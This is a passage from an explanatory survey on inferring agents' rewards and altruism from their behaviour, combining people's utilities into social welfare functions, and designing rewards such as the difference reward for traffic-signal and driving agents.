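Suppose a driver who yields loses 2 units of reward and the other driver gains 5. Yielding then has an effective reward of $5\lambda - 2$, compared with 0 for driving on. At $\lambda = 0.4$ the two are equal, so under the quantal response rule the driver yields half the time. A selfish driver with a private liking for yielding worth 2 would also yield half the time, as would a driver with $\lambda = 0.2$ and a liking worth 1. All three explanations fit the recordings equally well, no matter how often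 these two drivers meet.

Now suppose the driver also meets a second partner, who gains 10 from the same gap because they are about to miss their exit. For the altruistic driver, yielding is now worth $10 \times 0.4 - 2 = 2$, so with $\beta = 1$ this driver yields 88% of the time. The selfish driver with the private liking still yields half the time. In general, let $c$ be the private liking, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the advantages of yielding that the analyst infers from how often the driver yields to each partner. Then

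$$c - 2 + 5\lambda = d_1, \qquad c - 2 + 10\lambda = d_2, \qquad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{d_2 - d_1}{5}.$$

This calculation uses the partners' gains, 5 and 10, which an analyst would normally have to infer too. The partners' driving is evidence of these gains, because someone who badly needs a gap will give up more to get one. But the partners may also be altruistic, so their behaviour has the same two explanations.

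### Observing agents in different groups

With only one group, the shaping ambiguity remains even if the analyst knows every altruism level. But the shaping term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$ depends on the expected next state, which depends on what the other agents do. A new partner therefore changes the term, much as diverting the bridge road changed where the commuter's choice led.

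Two groups $g$ and $g'$ are sufficiently different for an agent if the equation

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{g}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s) \;=\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{g'}[\Phi'(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi'(s) \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

holds only when $\Phi$ and $\Phi'$ are the same constant. In that case, no false reward that depends on the agent's actions can fit its behaviour in both groups.

For a selfish agent, this determines the intrinsic reward up to a constant. For an agent that gives weight to others, errors in their estimated rewards can still cancel errors in its own, so the analyst needs to observe every agent in two sufficiently different groups. This requires only one extra agent. In a two-player game, for example, three agents can form three pairs, with each agent in two of them. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, under this condition, behaviour determines every altruism level exactly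 and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. They assume that the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium and that the analyst knows their precision.

To see why, suppose an analyst assumes a driver is half as altruistic as they really are. The analyst could compensate by doubling the partners' gains, but those gains would no longer fit how the partners themselves drive. The analyst could instead assume the driver likes yielding for its own sake, but this liking would have to vary by partner, and the driver has only one intrinsic reward.

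The second part of this argument needs a slightly stronger condition than the one stated, which covers how differently the partners behave but not how much they gain. If two selfish partners drive differently but earn the same average reward in every situation, the driver's behaviour can be explained equally well by altruism or by a private preference for situations that suit the partners. In the yielding example, this would happen if the second partner also gained 5. Exact ties should be rare, but altruism will be hard to estimate if all the partners gain similar amounts.

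### From recordings to altruism levels

In practice, the recordings are limited and the precision is unknown. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore use Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible set of rewards and updates it using the data. Their direct method computes the quantal response equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and checks how well it explains the recordings. Because computing equilibria is slow, their main method starts from policies:

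1. For each group, draw many policies that could plausibly have produced the recordings.
2. For each candidate set of intrinsic rewards and altruism levels, measure how far these policies are from the agents' quantal responses to each other.
3. Give the candidate a weight that shrinks exponentially as this gap grows, and combine the weights from all groups.

The gap that worked best is

$$\Delta(\pi) = \max_i \sum_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\sigma_i(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

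where $\sigma_i$ is agent $i$'s quantal response to the others' policies. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. Suppose the driver in the example yields to the second partner half the time. A private liking for yielding predicts exactly this, so its gap is 0. An altruism level of 0.4 predicts 88%, which gives a gap of 0.43. If the weight is $e^{-10\Delta}$, the altruism explanation gets about 77 times less weight.

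Villin and Dimitrakakis present this as inference without a fixed rule of behaviour. The method still relies on such a rule, because the gap compares policies with quantal responses, although it tolerates departures from them. They acknowledge that the gap may not reflect how people make mistakes. The starting probabilities also matter, because when the intrinsic rewards were left almost unrestricted, the estimates of those rewards were no better than random guesses.

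### Random games and an antisocial kitchen

The first test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. The players came from a pool of four agents with altruism levels between −5 and 5. Each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or spread over the four possible groups. The errors in the inferred altruism levels were as follows, on a scale where random guessing would score 1:

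| Method | One group | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-based method | 0.352 | 0.024 |
| Policy-based method, with a gap based on best responses | 1.431 | 0.392 |
| Direct method | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| Multi-agent inverse Q-learning | 0.855 | – |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | 3.313 | – |

If a random guess means a number drawn evenly from −5 to 5, the policy-based method was typically off by about 2.4 with one group and 0.6 with four. Even an error of 0.6 would be too large to reliably distinguish a selfish driver from one with a level of 0.4.

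The two older methods were tested with only one group, so the methods can be compared fairly only within the first column. The direct method did surprisingly well there, probably because the simulated agents followed exactly the rule it assumes. But it took about 6,200 seconds, compared with 384 for the policy-based method, and in games with four players it became less accurate as the number of recordings grew. In those games, using five groups greatly reduced the policy-based method's errors. However, adding more groups left fewer recordings for each.

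The second test checked whether the inferred rewards could be used to produce helpful behaviour. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a small kitchen based on Overcooked. One earned rewards for cooking soup, one for delivering it and one for both. Their altruism levels were between −0.25 and 0, so they were slightly antisocial, and they could get in each other's way, for example by blocking the pot. After inferring the rewards from 1,000 recordings, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI partner that maximised

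$$\hat r_{\text{replaced chef}} + \lambda_{\text{AI}}\;\hat r_{\text{remaining chef}} ,$$

where the hats mark inferred rewards. They varied $\lambda_{\text{AI}}$ from −8 to 8. The remaining chef selfishly pursued its own true reward.

When the method had seen all three pairs, the remaining chef did almost exactly as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards, whatever the value of $\lambda_{\text{AI}}$. The average error in the chef's total reward was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when the method had seen only one pair and 0.450 with rewards from multi-agent inverse Q-learning. With the inverse Q-learning rewards, raising the AI partner's altruism did not help the chef and sometimes harmed it.

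An altruistic partner can do harm if it is wrong about what the other agent wants. Suppose a chef blocks the pot out of spite, and the method infers that the chef likes standing there. A more altruistic AI partner will then do more to help the chef keep blocking the pot.

The kitchen is a good test of whether intrinsic rewards can be told apart from spite, but a weaker test of how well altruism can be measured, because the chefs' true altruism levels were all within 0.25 of each other. Both tests used only simulated agents.

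### Altruism and reward exchange

The altruism model also shows how much agents would have to care about each other to cooperate without transfers. Keeping a share $s$ of one's reward under reward exchange corresponds to an altruism level of $\lambda = (1-s)/s$. Willis and colleagues estimated a self-interest level of at least 0.29 for the apple-picking game Commons Harvest, which corresponds to an altruism level of about 2.4. Valuing the others' average reward as much as one's own ($\lambda = 1$) would probably not get selfish agents to cooperate in this game.

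The two models are equivalent only for agents that always choose the best action. Reward exchange also multiplies the whole reward by $s$, so an agent that follows the quantal response rule with a fixed precision would choose more randomly than an altruistic agent with the corresponding $\lambda$.

### Social value orientation on the road

Research on real drivers usually describes concern for others as an angle, called social value orientation. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought this measure from psychology into a game model of driving. A driver with angle $\varphi$ maximises

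$$\cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}} .$$

For two drivers, this corresponds to an altruism level of $\lambda = \tan\varphi$. A selfish driver is at 0°, a driver who values both rewards equally is at 45°, and a competitive driver with $\lambda = -1$ is at −45°. At 90°, only the other driver's reward counts, which no finite $\lambda$ can express. In psychological studies, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% mainly care about themselves.

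Schwarting and colleagues first learned reward functions from recordings of traffic on a US highway. To estimate a driver's angle, they predicted the driver's path for many possible angles and looked for the prediction closest to the actual path. In 92 merges, they compared the prediction errors with those of a baseline in which each driver treats the other cars as moving obstacles. Modeling the merge as a game between selfish drivers reduced the error by 5%. Using the best fixed angle for each merge reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%.

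The angles improved the predictions, but they may not measure concern for others. The method varies the angle while keeping the learned rewards fixed, so an unusually cautious driver can appear considerate. In one merge, a driver's estimated angle was selfish at two seconds and more prosocial at five, when the car dropped back to open a gap. It became selfish again once the other car had merged, though a person's values are unlikely to change twice in a few seconds. The angle is also hard to estimate when drivers barely affect each other. In a simulated merge with a known angle of 80°, the estimate was accurate only while the two cars interacted strongly.

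Later estimates vary even more. *SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) used Bayesian IRL to update the angles continuously. In one example, a car merged in front of another, and the estimate for the car behind rose from about 0° to 135°, then fell to about 22°. At 135° the weight on the driver's own reward is negative, which taken literally means the driver wanted to do badly. The car had only stayed slow while the other moved in. The full system, which also uses the other car's planned path, reduced the average distance between predicted and actual positions on the US recordings from 0.35 to 0.28 metres. That improvement is useful for a self-driving car, but it doesn't show that the angles measure drivers' values.

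Models of selfish drivers can also improve when they describe the drivers' own rewards better. In *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, Song (2026) studied drivers who cut into small gaps on German highways. Both drivers in the model are selfish and follow the quantal response rule. With rewards learned from data, up to 51% of the cut-ins the model predicted happened, compared with 4.4% for an older game model whose rewards came from a physical model of driving. Song did not test whether adding concern for others would improve the predictions further.

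An experiment with known scores provides clearer evidence. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 encounters in which 96 people controlled a simulated car or pedestrian at a crossing. They computed both players' angles at every moment. In the smoothest encounters, the two angles quickly came to total about 90°, because one player claimed priority and the other yielded. Before collisions, the total stayed below 90°. Who went first depended partly on the starting positions and speeds, so a player's angle partly reflects the situation, not only a lasting trait.

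Even here, yielding need not be altruistic. The first player to cross gained 50 points, but a collision reset both scores to zero, and then the car lost 100 points and the pedestrian lost 150. A selfish player who sees that the other won't stop should yield.

The order of moves also matters, because a driver who moves second may yield only to avoid a crash, and a model in which both drivers choose at once could misclassify this as altruism. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) concludes from six sets of real driving data that no single type of game describes all interactions between vehicles. In some, drivers act at the same time, while in others one acts first and the other responds. The paper also finds that when drivers act in turn, they more often keep the same order than alternate.

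Highway recordings also rarely show one driver with several partners, which is what the theorem requires. The German recordings cover 420 metres of road, which a car at 100 km/h crosses in about 15 seconds.

### What the model assumes about people

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards. They consider this reasonable for people who know each other, so the assumption fits colleagues in a kitchen better than strangers on a highway. Suppose the driver in the yielding example has an altruism level of 0.4 but can't tell that the second partner is about to miss an exit. The driver believes that both partners gain 5, and so yields to each of them half the time. An analyst who knows the true gains would wrongly conclude that the driver is selfish and has a private liking for yielding.

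*SocialDriveGen* (2025), a method for generating simulated traffic, limits concern for others to things a driver can infer about them, such as their safety and comfort. It also uses separate scales for concern for oneself and for others. A single scale would not distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone's safety, including their own.

The model also assumes that each agent has a single altruism level towards everyone. If the driver instead has a level of 0.4 towards the first partner and 0.2 towards the second, yielding has an effective reward of zero with both, and the analyst again infers that the driver is selfish and has a private liking. Observing more partners doesn't solve this, because each adds another unknown altruism level. It would help to observe the same pair in situations where the driver gives up the same amount by yielding but the partner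 gains different amounts.

The analyst also assumes that all agents are equally precise. If a driver is twice as precise as assumed, their choices look as if their effective reward were twice as large. When the partners' rewards are already known, the analyst will infer twice the driver's true altruism level.

Finally, the games are small. The kitchen, the largest that fitted into the memory of the researchers' graphics processor, had 3,420 states, a tiny fraction of the joint states of the four traffic signals. Signals also can't change neighbours as drivers do. A city could instead create new groups by installing different software at one junction and then another, and observing how the remaining controllers respond. But Villin and Dimitrakakis study games in which agents can swap places without changing how the game works, and a junction beside a highway ramp can't swap places with one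 on an ordinary street.

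## How are many people's rewards combined into one social objective?

A city that knew every resident's intrinsic reward and altruism level would still have to decide what to maximise. Suppose it can adopt one of two traffic plans that affect three residents. Plan A gives them utilities of 9, 9 and 1, where a resident's utility is the total reward they get from the plan. Plan B gives each of them 5. Plan A has the higher total, 19 against 15, but its worst-off resident gets 1 instead of 5. The city has to decide whether the total or the worst-off resident's utility matters more. Natarajan and colleagues faced the same decision with their four signals and gave them equal weights.

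### The power mean

Most of the welfare functions in common use belong to one family, the power mean. For $d$ people with positive utilities $u_i$ and weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, it is

$$M_p(u) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \;\text{ for } p \neq 0, \qquad M_0(u) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} u_i^{\,w_i}.$$

The weights determine whose utility counts for more, and $p$ determines how much priority the worse-off get. With equal weights, the two plans compare as follows:

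| $p$ | Rule | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ | Maximum | 9 | 5 |
| 1 | Average (utilitarian welfare) | 6.33 | 5 |
| 0 | Geometric mean (Nash welfare) | 4.33 | 5 |
| $-\infty$ | Minimum (egalitarian welfare) | 1 | 5 |

The plans tie when $p$ is about 0.29. A small gain for person $i$ raises the power mean in proportion to $w_i u_i^{\,p-1}$. At $p = 1$, the same gain counts equally for everyone. At $p = 0$, it counts nine times as much for the resident with a utility of 1 as for one with a utility of 9, and at $p = -1$ it counts 81 times as much. When $p$ is above 1, gains for better-off people count more. Armstrong and Mattei (2026) note in *Optimal Voting* that the maximum largely represents unfairness.

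When the situation changes over time, the city also has to decide whether to apply the rule at every step or after averaging each person's rewards over time. Suppose a junction can either alternate between two streets, giving one a reward of 9 and the other 1 each minute, or hold both at 4. If the city looks at the minimum every minute, holding is better, 4 against 1. If it first averages each street's rewards over two minutes, alternating is better, 5 against 4. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) apply the power mean at every step and then add up the discounted results. This would work badly for traffic lights if $p$ were very low, because somebody is always waiting at a red light.

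### Comparing one person's reward with another's

All of these rules assume that one person's 5 means the same as another's, which behaviour cannot establish. At best, it determines a person's reward up to an added constant and, unless the analyst knows the person's precision, a choice of units. Changing only the third resident's scale is enough to change which plan wins:

| Third resident's utilities under A and B | Higher sum | Higher geometric mean | Higher minimum |
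|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | A | B | B |
| 3 and 15 (multiplied by 3) | B | B | B |
| 11 and 15 (increased by 10) | A | A | A |

Adding a constant to a person's utilities raises both sums by the same amount, so it never changes their order, but the city needs common units to use the sum. The geometric mean doesn't need common units, because changing a person's units multiplies both means by the same factor. It does need a meaningful zero for each person, such as the utility of not travelling at all.

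Methods based on the quantal response rule often put people's utilities on a common scale by assuming that everyone chooses with equal precision. Suppose one commuter chooses a 20-minute route over a 22-minute one 73% of the time, and another does so 98% of the time. If we assume $\beta = 1$ for both, a minute appears to be worth about four times as much to the second commuter, whose time then gets four times the weight in a sum of utilities. But the second commuter may just pay more attention to travel times. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because a resident who barely cares about the outcome would then count as much as one whose job depends on it.

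### Arrow's theorem

If the city can't compare utilities between people, it has hardly any rules left for combining their preferences. Suppose, for example, that three residents rank a bus lane, a toll and a new road. The first prefers them in that order, the second prefers toll, road, bus lane, and the third prefers road, bus lane, toll. A majority prefers the bus lane to the toll, the toll to the road, and the road to the bus lane, so majority voting produces no winner.

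The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. With at least three options and no comparisons between people, no rule for ranking the options can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It gives a ranking whatever people's preferences are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- The ranking of two options depends only on people's preferences between those two.
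- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

More comparable information makes more rules possible. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list the ones that remain, drawing on earlier results, if the rule must also treat everyone alike:

| What the planner can compare between people | Possible rules |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| The size of gains and losses | Sum |
| Who is better off | Minimum or maximum |
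| Both | Sum, minimum or maximum |
| Both, and how many times better off one person is than another | Any power mean |

Measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't help if everyone's scale is different, so the impossibility result applies to separately inferred rewards, however accurate they are. Assuming equal precision puts the rewards in common units, which justifies adding them but doesn't show who is worst off. A city that wants to protect its worst-off residents has to identify them in some other way, such as a survey.

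A random survey of residents can estimate the average well, but not the minimum, because it may leave out the worst-off resident. If the survey covers 10% of residents, Berdoz and Wattenhofer's bound allows up to a 90% chance that the estimate misses the true minimum by more than the permitted error.

A city that chooses a voting rule is also choosing, roughly, a welfare function and thus how much priority to give the worse-off. Armstrong and Mattei study rules that give each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. They assume a large number of independent voters whose utilities follow the same distribution, and for each finite $p$ they find the points that maximize expected welfare. As $p$ rises, the best rule approaches plurality voting, which counts only first places. As $p$ falls, giving more priority to the worse-off, the best rule approaches one that counts only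 last places, provided that utilities are bounded away from zero.

Pooling people's choices has a similar effect. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), fitting one reward function to many people's comparisons selects the Borda winner, the option that wins the largest share of its comparisons on average. Suppose 60 residents would gain 1 from a new road and 40 would lose 5. If everyone always chooses what they prefer, the road wins 60% of the comparisons, although it lowers total utility by 140. If they follow the quantal response rule with $\beta = 1$, it wins only 44%, because people with little at stake choose more randomly. Mistakes therefore carry some information about how much people care, but according to the paper, comparisons still cannot always identify the best option.

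### Learning a planner's rule from past decisions

A planner may have followed a welfare function without ever stating it. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) try to recover that function from the planner's judgements. They assume that the function is a power mean and that the learner knows everyone's utilities.

Suppose a planner chooses plan B over plan A. If the three residents count equally, $p$ must be below 0.29. The same choice could also come from a planner who adds up utilities and gives the third resident more than half of the weight. Suppose the planner then chooses plan C, with utilities of 8, 8 and 2, over B. With equal weights, $p$ must also be above about −0.04. A weighted sum would favor C over B only if the third resident had less than half of the weight, so no weighted sum can explain both choices.

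Pardeshi and colleagues study two versions of this task. In one, the planner gives every option a number for its social welfare. In the other, the learner only sees which of two options the planner prefers, which is closer to what a city's archives contain. For a given accuracy, the number of examples needed grows with the number of people $d$ as follows:

| Planner's judgements | Known weights | Unknown weights |
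|---|---|---|
| Numbers | No growth | $d \log d$ |
| Choices between pairs | $\log d$ | $d \log d$ |

If the planner picks the wrong option of a pair with probability $\rho$, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, which is 4 when $\rho = 0.25$ and 25 when $\rho = 0.4$. For a million residents with separate unknown weights, $d \log_2 d$ is about 20 million, far more decisions than a city ever makes. A city would have to group its residents, for instance by district, and learn one weight per group.

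These guarantees mean that the learned rule will predict the planner's judgements nearly as well as the best power mean does, as long as new decisions resemble the old ones, but the learned $p$ may still be wrong. The guarantees also assume that the learner finds the best-fitting $p$ and weights, which is hard because the fitting problem is non-convex. In practice, the researchers try many values of $p$ and adjust the weights step by step for each.

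They tested this with data from a US charity that distributes donated food. An earlier project had modelled how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and staff, valued hundreds of possible recipients. The researchers simulated a planner that gave these stakeholders random weights. With more examples and less noise, the learned weights came closer to the true ones. When the planner only compared pairs, the estimates of $p$ varied much more when the true value was −1.62 than when it was 1.62. The researchers suggest this is because changing a negative $p$ has less effect on how well the rule fits. If so, the method will be least reliable for measuring how strongly a planner favours the worse-off.

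The study contains no decisions by a real planner. The stakeholders' utilities also came from models of their pairwise choices, so the scale problem applies here too. Changing the units or zero points of some stakeholders' utilities could change the learned rule.

*Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* also infers a social objective for cooperating populations. But it assumes the social cost is quadratic and learns only its weights, so it cannot determine whether the group would rather maximise total reward or protect its worst-off members.

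### If past decisions were unjust

A rule learned from past decisions can preserve the injustices in those decisions, as with the operator who kept pedestrians waiting. If a city has long sent through-traffic into its poorest district, the learned welfare function would probably give that district a low weight.

Pardeshi and colleagues respond that learning the rule can help people understand biases in past decisions and design better measures of fairness. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) adds that any policy based on predictions advances some social preferences, even if nobody has stated them. Identifying the welfare function a policy maximises can reveal these preferences and show whether the policy does what its designers intended. Residents can also challenge a published weight of 0.1 for their district more easily than they can challenge an archive of signal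 timings.

A bias may be hard to detect, however. A planner who chooses plan A over plan B may be counting everyone equally and maximising the sum, or maximising the geometric mean but giving the third resident less than about 27% of the weight. An analyst needs decisions in which someone else would be the worst-off to tell these apart. The planner who maximises the sum would also accept a plan that gives the first resident 1 and the others 9, but a planner who is biased only against the third resident might not.

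Pardeshi and colleagues also argue that restricting the rule to the family of power means reduces the risk of imitating a planner with the wrong model. But a power mean can have any weights, so the restriction still allows unjust rules. A city could impose equal weights and learn only $p$, but the utilities might still be biased. For example, residents who have never had a bus service leave no record of how much they would use one. These replies are good reasons to learn a past planner's rule to examine it, but not to let a controller maximise it.

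### Keeping several value systems

A city could also learn from its residents' choices instead of its officials' decisions. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* that a single average can misrepresent the residents. Suppose half of all travellers care only about speed and half only about price. One route scores 1 for speed and 0 for price, another scores 0 for speed and 1 for price, and a third scores 0.6 for both. An average traveller who cares equally about speed and price would take the third route, but no actual traveller would.

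Their method therefore sorts people into clusters. Everyone shares the same scores for how well each option serves each value, such as speed or comfort, but each cluster has its own weights on the values, called a value system. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each person to the value system that best predicts their choices.
2. Adjust the scores and weights to predict the choices in each cluster better, while keeping the value systems distinct.

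This can get stuck in a poor solution, so an outer loop keeps several candidates, randomly changes some and retains the better ones. The quality measure rises when the value systems predict people's choices better and when the two most similar systems disagree more often.

The researchers used a survey in which 388 Swiss rail travellers each chose between two train routes nine times. They assumed three values: time, cost and comfort, where comfort meant fewer changes and more frequent trains. One value system for everyone predicted 80.7% of choices and put nearly all the weight on comfort. Three value systems predicted 84.5%:

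| Cluster | Travellers | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

Extra clusters almost always improve the fit, so the gain of four percentage points is weak evidence that there are three kinds of traveller. Trip purpose is better evidence because the method did not use it. Business travellers made up 23% of the time cluster, compared with 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost cluster, compared with 8% of the sample.

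The results also depend on the researchers' decisions. Their quality measure was highest with two clusters, but they preferred three because two predicted hardly more choices correctly than one. The definition of comfort matters even more. In 28% of the comparisons, neither route was better on both changes and frequency, and the researchers left the model free to rank either one as more comfortable. They suspect that this freedom is why the single value system relied almost entirely on comfort, which taken literally would mean that the typical rail traveller hardly cares about time or money. When they stopped giving priority to matching the definitions of the three values, the weights became 0.15 for time, 0.35 for cost and 0.50 for comfort.

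*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions and learns a policy for each cluster. After an initial round of clustering, the new method runs its current policies, asks people to compare the results, and updates the clusters and policies. So far, the people have been simulated. In one test, 15 firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives by any means. With feedback on its own policies, the new method predicted 96.8% of their preferences in new comparisons, and the largest loss of utility compared with the best policies was about 0.1. The older method, which had only a fixed set of comparisons, still predicted 91.5% of preferences, but its largest loss was about 45 and its policies were useless, so accurate predictions of people's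 choices are not enough to show that a reward is safe to maximise.

In the other test, 28 simulated drivers had 14 different value systems, each a set of weights on arriving, safety and comfort. The method grouped the drivers into four to six clusters and predicted 90.8% of their preferences.

Clustering people by their values shows how they disagree but doesn't settle the disagreement. A railway can recommend different routes to different travellers, but everyone at a junction shares one traffic-light plan. The largest cluster will usually have the most influence if a city maximises the sum of people's utilities, whereas the smallest may determine the choice if the city maximises the lowest utility. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes combining value systems as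 a separate task from estimating them.

### Letting drivers vote at the junction

Instead of setting the weights in advance, a city could let drivers vote on them. Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, tested this at a simulated junction of two one-way roads. They trained one neural network to minimise stops and another to minimise waiting time. Every five seconds, the drivers approaching the junction vote for one of these objectives, and their votes become the weights $w$. Under majority voting the winning objective gets all the weight, and under proportional voting each gets its share of the votes. The controller then chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

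$$w_{\text{stops}}\; q_{\text{stops}}(a) + w_{\text{wait}}\; q_{\text{wait}}(a),$$

where $q$ is each network's estimate of the long-run reward, rescaled so that the values of the two actions add up to 1.

The rescaling uses the same exponential formula as the quantal response rule, and it doesn't remove the problem of units. Suppose keeping the present light saves 2 stops, switching saves 60 seconds of waiting, and the votes are evenly split. If waiting is measured in seconds, keeping the light scores 0.44 and switching scores 0.56. If it is measured in minutes, the scores are about 0.57 and 0.43, so the same votes lead to the opposite decision.

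Korecki and colleagues simulated an hour of traffic 100 times at each of six traffic levels, with half of the drivers preferring fewer stops and half preferring shorter waits. The network for minimizing stops never changed the lights, so almost nobody stopped more than once, but drivers on one road waited indefinitely. The network for minimizing waiting time changed the lights constantly, which kept waits short but caused many stops. Majority and proportional voting both avoided these extremes, and proportional voting did better at four of the six traffic levels. A fixed formula that multiplied the two objectives did better than proportional voting in light traffic, but voting balanced the objectives better in heavy traffic.

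The main argument for voting is that drivers stuck at a permanent red light would start voting for shorter waits. The simulation doesn't test this, because each driver's preference stays the same and only the mix of drivers at the junction changes. Pedestrians and nearby residents have no vote.

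## How should rewards be written when one designer controls every agent?

A city that has settled on a social objective can give its signal controllers any reward it likes because it owns their software, and a company can do the same with a fleet of driverless vehicles. These agents have no interests of their own, so nobody has to pay or persuade them. A single program could in principle choose every action, but even the four signals that Natarajan and colleagues studied had about 43 million joint states. Designers therefore often have each agent learn separately, and they look for rewards that will lead the agents to a good joint result.

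### Local rewards and team rewards

The simplest choice is to reward each controller for its own junction, but these local rewards can conflict. If controller A is rewarded only for shortening its own queue, it releases its 6 cars, even though 12 cars then wait at junction B.

Alternatively, every controller could receive the same team reward, such as minus the number of cars waiting in the whole city. A controller then never gains by harming the city, but it has trouble learning which of its actions helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

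Suppose a city has 100 signals, each with its own controller, and the queue at each junction varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 cars. One controller tries a new timing that shortens its own queue by 2 cars and affects no other queue. If its reward depends only on its own queue, it needs to try the old and new timings about 50 times each before the improvement reaches two standard errors. If its reward depends on the total queue over all junctions, which has a standard deviation of 50 cars, it needs about 5,000 tries of each. It would probably need more in practice, because the other 99 controllers also keep changing their timings.

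*Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) reports a failure of this kind on a road network with 196 signals. Signals performed well when they learned from the results at their own junction or at junctions up to two steps away, but performance collapsed when every signal learned from the results of the whole network.

Several recent controllers use rewards that fall between purely local and network-wide. *CoordLight* (2026) rewards each signal for short queues on both its incoming and its outgoing lanes. The outgoing lanes of one junction are the incoming lanes of the next, so each signal's reward also depends on its neighbours' queues. If the 12 cars at B wait on the road from A, controller A would get −12 for releasing its cars and −6 for holding them, so it would hold them. *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture* (2025) adds a regional term to each signal's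 local reward, because travel times across a network are hard to trace back to one signal's action. *VLALight* (2026) combines the change in a signal's own queue after one step with the change in the whole network's queue after three steps.

With mixtures like these, the designer has to guess how far a signal's effects reach and how much they should count.

### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, describe a reward that follows directly from the total. If $G(a)$ is the total outcome when the agents take the joint action $a$, and $G(a_{-i})$ is the outcome without agent $i$, then agent $i$ receives

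$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i}).$$

They call this reward the wonderful life utility, after Frank Capra's film about a man who sees what the world would be like if he had never existed. It is now more commonly called the difference reward.

For example, a fleet operator might route ten cars over two roads. Road A takes 60 minutes, and road B takes $6k$ minutes when $k$ cars use it, so the total travel time is $60(10-k) + 6k^2$. If every car minimises its own time, all ten can end up on road B, for a total of 600 car-minutes.

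Here $G$ is minus the total travel time. Removing a car from road A saves 60 minutes, so that car's difference reward is −60. Removing a car from road B eliminates its own trip and speeds up the others, saving $6k^2 - 6(k-1)^2 = 12k - 6$ minutes in total.

| Cars on road B | Total car-minutes | Own travel time on B | Difference reward on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 456 | 24 | −42 |
| 5 | 450 | 30 | −54 |
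| 6 | 456 | 36 | −66 |
| 10 | 600 | 60 | −114 |

With five cars on each road, switching would lower a car's reward from −54 to −60 if it left B, and from −60 to −66 if it left A. No car therefore gains by switching, and the total of 450 minutes is also the lowest possible. The 54 minutes counted against a car on B include 30 for its own trip and 24 for the delay it causes the other four. The difference reward therefore acts like a congestion toll, without any payment.

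This works because $G(a_{-i})$ does not depend on what agent $i$ does. If the agent changes its action from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ while the others keep theirs, that term cancels:

$$D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

An agent that improves its difference reward improves the total by the same amount. A team reward has this property too, but it also changes when other agents change their actions. Under a team reward, a car on road A could get anything from −450 to −600, depending on the others, while its difference reward is always −60. Wolpert and Tumer's earlier *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* warned that team rewards are often a poor choice because agents have difficulty learning from them.

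The guarantee covers only one agent changing at a time. If all ten cars start on road B and switch at once, they all end up on road A, and the total is again 600. It also does not ensure that the agents find the best joint outcome. In the version of the stag hunt described earlier, both hunters earn nothing if their choices differ. If both hunt hare, they earn 2 in total, and this drops to 0 if one of them switches to stag. Under the difference reward, neither gains by switching alone, although hunting stag together would earn 6.

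### What the counterfactual costs

A designer can calculate the outcome without one of ten cars in a line of arithmetic. Doing the same for each of 196 signals might take 197 traffic simulations, one with every controller and 196 that each leave out a different one.

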